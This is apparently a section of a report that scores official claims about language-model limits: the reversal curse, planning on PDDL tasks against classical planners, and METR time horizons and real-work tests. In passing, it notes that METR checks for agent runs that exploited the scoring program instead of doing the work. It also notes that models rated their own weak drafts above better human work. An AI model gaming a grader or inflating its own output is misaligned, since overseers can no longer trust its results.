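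*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when a sentence gives a name and then a description, a model that learns from left to right gets practice at predicting the description from the name but not the name from the description. This training method does seem to be why such models fail to recall facts in reverse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which the left-to-right model Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the failure survives training on trillions of tokens because a few names appear constantly and most appear rarely, so many facts may turn up in one order only. Its remedy is to train on the text backwards as well, with names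 kept intact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a one-layer transformer mathematically. In their simplified model, one block of weights links names to descriptions and another links descriptions to names. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the right links in the first block, but in the second it leaves the right name with the same score as every wrong one. Adding empty statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice" gives the right name a higher score. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which may not hold in a real model. Still, adding such statements raised a small pretrained model's accuracy on realistic reversals from near zero to as much as 50%, without training it on any reversed facts. This is good evidence against the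 view that the failure is inherent in left-to-right models.

In tests from 2025 and 2026, results differ depending on whether the fact is in the training data or in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model almost never reversed the facts after training on the documents, but almost always did when the same documents were in the prompt. Training partly succeeded when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has a second way to conclude that eagles are birds.

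Reasoning models can do somewhat better. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about the invented celebrities, then rewarded it for reaching correct answers through long reasoning. Asked which diver swam with the Kraken, the model generated names one at a time, recalled what each was known for and stopped when it found a match. This works only if the right name comes up and the model checks it correctly. The success rate on a single attempt stayed low, well below the model's rate with the facts in its prompt. Without the reasoning, allowing sixteen attempts instead of one did not improve the success rate.

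*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For facts it could reproduce in their original context, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the usual order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning switched on, it answered about 95% and 93%.

| Where the fact is | Early result | Later result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the weights, learned in one order only | GPT-3: about 0% (Berglund and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: failed without reasoning, low success with it (Chaudhry and colleagues) | Persisted |
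| In the weights, learned from ordinary text | GPT-4: 33% (Berglund and colleagues) | GPT-5: 74%, or about 93% with reasoning (Calderon and colleagues) | Narrowed |
| In the prompt | GPT-3: 97–100% (Berglund and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash: nearly perfect (Lampinen and colleagues) | Overcome before May 2024 |
| Found by search | Celebrities' parents were easy to find on Google (Berglund and colleagues) | No separate score | Probably overcome for public facts |

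The last row is an inference. A search engine can find a page whichever name the user types, and once that page is in the context window, the model can easily reverse the fact it states. Bengio wrote that a web browser effectively expands what a system can do. But search doesn't help with a fact that isn't on any page the system can reach.

The claim as worded is scored **persisted**, because training a model on a sentence in one order still doesn't automatically let it answer in the other. The underlying problem, that models can use knowledge only in something like the form in which they learned it, is scored **narrowed**. Neither has an error-halving time. The failure rate for the claim as worded was close to 100% at both dates, so there were no halvings and the formula divides by zero. The failure rates for the underlying problem come from different tests, 67% on questions about celebrities'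 children and about 7% on questions from Wikipedia, so the apparent drop of more than three halvings can't be used to calculate a halving time.

Both verdicts could be too harsh, since OpenAI and Google have replaced all the models in these experiments. The "persisted" verdict also depends on tests that add a few facts to an already trained model, which isn't how models learn most of what they know. This matters less because Berglund and colleagues cite work that found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

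### Earlier attempts to keep score

The best-known scorings concern the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. One prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. When GPT-3 appeared later that year, he co-wrote an article with a new list. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

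The blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 for his 2022 essay *My Bet*. The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of six from the later list. Alexander also tried a similar prompt each time, to make sure that OpenAI hadn't patched only the published examples.

That check was sensible, but the exercise has weaknesses. Alexander was arguing for a position and marked the answers himself. On the GPT-2 list, the error-halving time is about 13 months with his generous marking and 24 months with strict marking. When the model gave the wrong location for a set of lost keys, he reworded the prompt as a plain question and got the right answer. That is useful evidence about the underlying problem, but it changes the test. Every item was also on the list because an earlier model had failed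 it, so the failure rate started at 100%, and even an equally weak model with different faults would have passed a few.

A bet avoids some of this by fixing the terms in advance. A reader called Vitor had argued that the image generator DALL-E muddled complicated requests because it lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander thought a larger model of the same kind would fix most of the mistakes, and they made a three-year bet. The drawback is that people can only bet on something they can observe. If the pictures improved enough, Alexander would win, but Vitor could still doubt that the program had a model of the world.

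Another method is to invert a prediction and ask which version fits events better. Marcus said that all seven of his predictions for 2024 had come true. A critic inverted each one and gave him about three and a quarter out of seven. They agreed that nobody had found a robust solution to hallucinations. They disagreed about "no massive advance", because Marcus had named GPT-5 as the yardstick and it had not appeared, while the critic counted the arrival of reasoning models. "Modest lasting corporate adoption" was hard to score because companies were trying AI everywhere, and Marcus objected that a trial isn't adoption.

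Inverting a claim helps expose empty wording, though it won't settle arguments like these. The opposite of the interim report's "not always" claim about consistency is a standard that no person meets, so that claim is empty. The opposite of the Scholz claim is that a model trained on the sentence can automatically answer the reversed question. That is reasonable to expect, but the experiments contradict it, so the Scholz claim had content.

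### Does fixing the examples fix the problem?

Alexander argues that the examples were supposed to be the evidence. Marcus had concluded from GPT-2's mistakes that its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that it was time to consider different approaches. If bigger models of the same design stop making those mistakes and similar new ones, the mistakes can't have shown that the design was at fault. Critics who respond each time with a harder list are assuming a deeper deficiency that none of their examples has shown.

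Alexander also gave the best reply to this argument. ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, would answer a "hello" an hour into a conversation as if the conversation had just begun. A programmer could correct that, and ELIZA would still understand nothing. So fixing one example doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right about what GPT models lack.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internal representations of models after the reversal repair. Training the models to fill in hidden words raised reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another. If either model had stored the two orders as one fact, its representations of them should have been closely related, but they were far apart. In the 45% model, a simple classifier could not distinguish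 a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The models appear to have stored a second entry for the reversed question, although the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link might exist.

Calderon and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that their models hold the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. They base this on the finding that, in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for the models than ordinary ones. This is probably weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model given four names can use what it has learned about each one, which requires only the original direction.

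A verdict of "overcome" on an underlying problem requires a repair to succeed on new examples as well as the published ones. Chaudhry and colleagues ran this test on an older remedy, in which a model writes out further implications of its training documents and then trains on those too. Reversal improved on the facts that had received this treatment, most likely because the new material contained the test questions, but it did not improve on a second set of facts without the treatment. The reasoning method produced a smaller gain, which held on both sets. A scorer who had seen only the results from the first set would have credited the wrong method.

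## Scoring the claim that models cannot plan

No official body in this period went so far as to say that language models cannot plan. The UK government called them "less reliable" at long-term planning. Its companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), credited them with "limited planning and reasoning abilities" and noted that they often failed at simple problems. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an independent expert report, listed planning among the complex tasks on which AI "trails behind" people. The interim international report discussed planning mostly in relation to agents. It called agents "particularly unreliable" at tasks with many steps and suggested combining language models with search and planning methods.

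The phrase "less reliable" also rests on tests of agents. A footnote describes four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, that were inconsistent at listing the BBC's top ten news articles and failed to find out who had recently joined a company. An agent can fail at such tasks because it planned badly or because it couldn't operate a website. Agents' long projects therefore get a separate score, and this section covers only planning in the strict sense, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

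### A delivery problem in PDDL

Researchers usually describe such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* defines the types of object, the possible relationships between them and the available actions. A *task file* lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. Suppose that a truck and a package are both in Paris, a road connects Paris and London, and the goal is to get the package to London. The domain file could define driving like this:

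```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

In words, a truck can drive between two cities if it is in the city of departure and a road connects them. Afterwards it is in the city of arrival and no longer in the one it left. Loading and unloading have similar definitions, and a valid plan has three steps:

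| Action | What must be true before | What is true after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load the package in Paris | Truck and package are in Paris | Package is in the truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck is in Paris, and a road connects the cities | Truck is in London |
| Unload the package in London | Truck is in London with the package in it | Package is in London |

A program called a validator can check any plan. It goes through the actions in order, checking that each action's conditions hold and then updating the facts. At the end it compares the facts with the goal. If a model leaves out the loading step, the unloading step fails, however sensible the plan sounds. No person has to judge the answer, and any plan that passes is correct.

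A plan is quick to check but can take very long to find, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly as objects are added to the task. Ten trucks that can each be in any of ten cities allow ten billion arrangements, even before any packages are added. Programs called classical planners search these possibilities, using rules of thumb to identify promising actions. Researchers compare these programs in the International Planning Competition (IPC).

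### From PlanBench to the first reasoning models

PlanBench, developed by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in 2022 and 2023, tests language models on small tasks of this kind. In its best-known domain, Blocksworld, the model has to restack blocks by moving one at a time. The tasks had at most five blocks, and none needed more than 16 steps. GPT-4 still produced correct plans only about 34% of the time, according to the United Nations University (UNU). PlanBench is the only planning benchmark listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, so the earlier assessors would probably have accepted it as a fair test.

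Valmeekam and colleagues also tested disguised tasks, which kept the rules of Blocksworld but changed the names so that nothing in the text mentioned blocks or stacking. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses names only as labels. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that the disguise had caused language models to fail almost completely, and that some early models had not solved a single disguised task. This was good evidence that the models had relied more on what they had read about stacking blocks than on the rules they were given.

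The first reasoning models did better, but only in some domains. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a classical planner limited to ten minutes per problem, solved 97.9%. O1 and Claude both solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem. In Tidybot, where a robot tidies a house and objects get in each other's way, each solved one of 19 problems. In Barman, where a robot bartender must track which glasses are clean, o1 solved four of 14 and Claude solved one. Sometimes o1 gave no plan because it had concluded that no solution existed.

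These problems were all more than ten years old, so some of them were probably in the models' training data. Goebel and Zips were unsure whether the perfect scores came from reasoning or memorization.

### A contest with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 IPC. Many were far larger than anything in PlanBench. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, including the winners of two tracks of the 2023 IPC, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

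GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved 245, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The table breaks these totals down by domain, with 45 tasks in each.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
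| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
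| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because OpenAI had trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning. The results for two other models support this explanation, since the type of training seems to have mattered more than the release date. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 157 tasks, while GPT-4.1, which came out a few months later and isn't a reasoning model, solved 20.

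Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Each model had only one attempt per task, and scores varied by a few tasks for no obvious reason. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more tasks with disguised names than with the real ones.

The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that this is because a simple recipe can solve such problems. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which works for any number of blocks and requires hardly any search. Following a recipe counts as planning here because people also plan this way, and the official claim was about how reliably models manage such tasks, whatever method they use.

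### Random strings for names

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the tasks, in which Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. In the delivery example, "truck" might become "xq7f" and "drive" might become "b2mk", with the rules unchanged. A model then has to work from the rules, without general knowledge of trucks and roads. GPT-4.1 solved none of these tasks, and GPT-5 fell from 205 solved to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, but it needed much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

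The disguise isn't perfect. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It could identify Sokoban, for instance, from the grid and the rules for pushing, and then could draw on anything about Sokoban in its training data.

However, it never recognised the other four domains, Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. Its total there fell by seven, from 141 to 134, when random names replaced the real ones. In the four domains that it recognised, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, the total should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains. Some help from memory remains possible, because a model may benefit from a resemblance that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

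### Later results on PlanBench

At least one newer model gets nearly full marks on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on four of its task sets. Gemini solved between 97% and 99% of each, including 97% of the disguised Blocksworld tasks. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49%. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on the much larger IPC tasks, though it may be because GPT-5.4 did less reasoning before it answered.

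The researchers then built a system in which the model translates the request into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. With this help, GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one task set and 100% on the other three, while Gemini's scores hardly changed. The interim international report had suggested a similar remedy in 2024. The planner doesn't always help. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 3 Flash scored 76% alone and 68% with the planner.

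The grading in this study was less reliable than in the IPC comparison. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each plan with a reference solution. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6.8 percentage points on average. A score of 97% is therefore not clearly above the 95% needed for a verdict of "overcome".

### Steps and possibilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that planning consists of two abilities and that only one of them is improving. Their benchmark has 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process. Some are about single steps, such as what will be true after a given action. Others are about all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any of them could bring about a certain situation, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Such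 facts are called landmarks, and "the package is in the truck" is one in the delivery example.

To separate the abilities, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They judged that a version with two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity:

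P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of getting the step-by-step part of a question right and a 10% chance of getting the other part right succeeds 9.5% of the time. Perfecting the step-by-step part would raise this only to 10%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved step-by-step ability but barely changed the ability to survey what is possible. With reasoning, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights scored 93% on checking plans and 7% on questions about which actions could ever become available. It scored 57% on questions about which situations were reachable, and 70% when the researchers supplied a complete list of the possibilities. When it had to write a program to produce that list, it scored 35%, mostly because its code described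 the task wrongly.

This might help explain the poor results in Sokoban, where one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable and the player has to notice what is no longer possible. But Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion weights. This report's verdicts are about leading models, which may not share the weakness.

### Objections to the good results

The easiest objection to accept is that language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A classical planner is the better choice for anyone who already has a complete PDDL description. Few people therefore have a reason to use language models for formal planning, so there is little evidence from deployment. The claim is about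 whether models can plan at all, so the resources they need don't affect the verdict.

Language models also do not guarantee a shortest plan. Taking every tower apart before rebuilding it is valid but wasteful, and classical planners remain much better when the task requires the shortest solution. But the officials never mentioned shortest plans, and people seldom find them either.

The domains where Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly matter more. In Rovers, it solved 16 tasks, while LAMA, the weakest of the three planners overall, solved 34. Gemini's failures in Miconic are stranger, because a lift can always fetch its passengers one at a time. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini failed nine. Some of these tasks have hundreds of passengers, so Gemini probably made a mistake somewhere in a very long plan, which is close to what the UK government meant by "less reliable".

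Success in PDDL also doesn't carry over to every other kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) is a benchmark of spatial problems involving concepts such as knots, order and enclosure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied with the competition winners, scored 4.2% on the benchmark's planning tasks, and the much newer GPT-6 Astra scored 49.8%. On the easy level, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%.

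Finally, a PDDL file specifies which facts matter, which actions exist and what counts as success, whereas a person who asks for help with a trip leaves most of this for the model to work out. La Malfa and colleagues included some tasks in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on finding a free slot in people's calendars, 84% on arranging meetings in different places and 98% on planning trips, but GPT-5.4 scored only 5% on planning trips.

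The researchers looked into the low trip scores and found that the instructions were ambiguous. The answer key counted a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. A traveller could reasonably mean either. A good human assistant would probably have asked which, but the benchmark cannot reward asking. The requests still state most of their constraints, which ordinary requests often don't, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle very vague instructions.

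### The verdicts

As worded, the claim that models are less reliable at long-term planning is scored **narrowed**. The IPC tasks suit this wording better than PlanBench does, because a 16-step plan is hardly long-term. Nobody ran GPT-4, the leading model of October 2023, on the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 failed 94% of them and GPT-3.5 failed all of them, so GPT-4 would presumably have failed between 94% and 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 32% about 28 months after the British paper. The failure rate therefore halved roughly every 17 or 18 months on average, but the decline was uneven, since most of the improvement came with reasoning models.

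The verdict would change from "narrowed" to "overcome" if a leading model failed no more than 5% of new tasks of this size, or if skilled people were found to fail as often as the models do. People may well fail that often, because few would write out several hundred steps without a mistake, but the comparison includes no human scores. It also includes none of the leading models of December 2026, so "narrowed" may already be too harsh.

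The underlying problem, that models can't reliably work out a course of action in an unfamiliar situation, is also scored as **narrowed**, but with less confidence. On problems with disguised names, GPT-4.1 failed 100% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 36% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra still failed half of the planning tasks in *MindTopo*. The 2026 edition of the international report says models have "more advanced planning" than in January 2025. It also lists carrying out long-term plans among the abilities a system would need to cause loss of control, and judges that current systems show only early signs of these abilities.

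A verdict of "overcome" would require leading models to succeed in domains that researchers invented after their training, working from requests in ordinary language, and users to report similar results in real work. The verdict would drop to "persisted" if leading models failed in these domains about as often as GPT-4 did, because their gains on disguised tasks would then seem to come from familiarity with the older domains.

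## Scoring the claim that models fail at long, multi-step work

Most of the officials' complaints about long tasks concerned carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The UK government had said that models were unreliable over many steps and that agents got stuck in loops and "cannot self-correct". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had said that models had trouble with multi-step tasks. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, published results for five models already in public use. AISI (2024) found that they could not carry out longer sequences of actions as agents. Bengio's interim report, published the same month, made the related statement that there was "not yet any substantial evidence" of AI automating sophisticated cyberattacks.

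AISI's document isn't in the table of claims, so its finding doesn't count towards any totals. The finding is still worth scoring because AISI's staff ran the tests themselves, while the other bodies relied mostly on outside research.

### Why length hurts

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole job. Its chance of completing n steps is then 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 steps. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%.

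| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The agents in the first two rows would perform almost identically on single questions, but the first has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps and the second a job of 693. The number of steps an agent can manage is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so if developers halve the error rate every few months, the manageable length doubles every few months, even though scores on short tests may barely rise.

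One mistake usually doesn't ruin the job. Programmers often make mistakes and still deliver working programs, because they run the code, see it fail and fix it. If an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, then a fraction e × (1 − r) of its steps stay wrong. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired errors. An agent that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none has the same chance, as does one that errs on 5% and repairs 98%.

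Correcting a mistake takes extra steps, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The agent also has to notice the mistake, which is easy when a program crashes and hard when the mistake was a poor choice of what to investigate. Even then, an agent stuck in a loop may have the error message in its context window and still repeat the action that caused it. As remedies, the UK government suggested scaffolds that help agents find and correct their own errors, and better ways of breaking a long task into small steps.

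### How METR computes a time horizon

None of the 2023 and 2024 documents defined "long". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a definition in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time.

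METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR then connects a model to a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

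The last step is to fit a curve. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, METR assumes that

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, though people often read it that way. METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on one another, as when somebody debugs a complicated system and each fix exposes a problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore don't count as a thousand-hour task.

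The series starts with GPT-2, which *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* puts at two seconds. The figures below for later models come from METR, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
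| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
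| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and seven weeks later Opus 4.6 had already reached half that.

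METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week figure shouldn't be added to the table as if it came from the same test.

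### The gap between 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The two horizons can differ greatly. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* records a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes when METR first tested the model, on its older set of tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although its 50% horizon was much longer.

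If Opus 4.5 failed only because it made independent, irreparable mistakes at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The actual figure was less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than compounding mistakes alone would predict. In METR's formula, β was about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by only about a third.

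METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures had come from random errors adding up over many steps, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. For many tasks, the agent seems to have lacked a necessary skill, which it would also have lacked on a shorter task. This is some evidence against the officials' view that the number of steps was the problem.

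Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives a more recent 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, for Mythos. The figure is third-hand, because the article cites a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick. If it is right, the 80% horizon rose nearly sevenfold in about half a year, though METR changed its set of tasks in between.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which people would want for work that needs high reliability, such as payroll. Estimating one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is a guess based on only those two levels.

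### Doubts about the measure

The simplest criticism is that METR has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Thirty-one tasks take at least eight hours, but METR has human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written in April 2026 before the Mythos result, predicted that the intervals would be too wide to tell Mythos from Opus 4.6, and they do overlap almost completely. *How to game the METR plot* adds that with so few long tasks, success on a handful of them, through luck or training on similar material, can change the headline figure a lot.

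The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that time horizons overstate some of the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025. The finding doesn't diminish the gains since then, which came on the part of the scale where difficulty rises steadily. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

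They also note that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

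The most serious complaint is that the tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are tidier than real jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole work than when an automatic check scored it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

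The November update was meant to address this with tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to mark. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

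### Freelance projects, office work and research

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. Its score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

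That is a sixteenfold rise in successes, and it left the first result badly out of date as a reason to dismiss agents after about a year. A client would still be unhappy with 59% of the work. Anthropic also published the new score itself, when it launched the product.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. When staff graded the work by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

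The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and rated their own output above better work by people. An agent that rates its own weak draft above a better one has no reason to revise it, so r in the repair formula is close to zero for that kind of mistake, even if the agent is good at fixing code that crashes. Epoch's staff apply high standards to a narrow kind of work, and a different office might well be less demanding.

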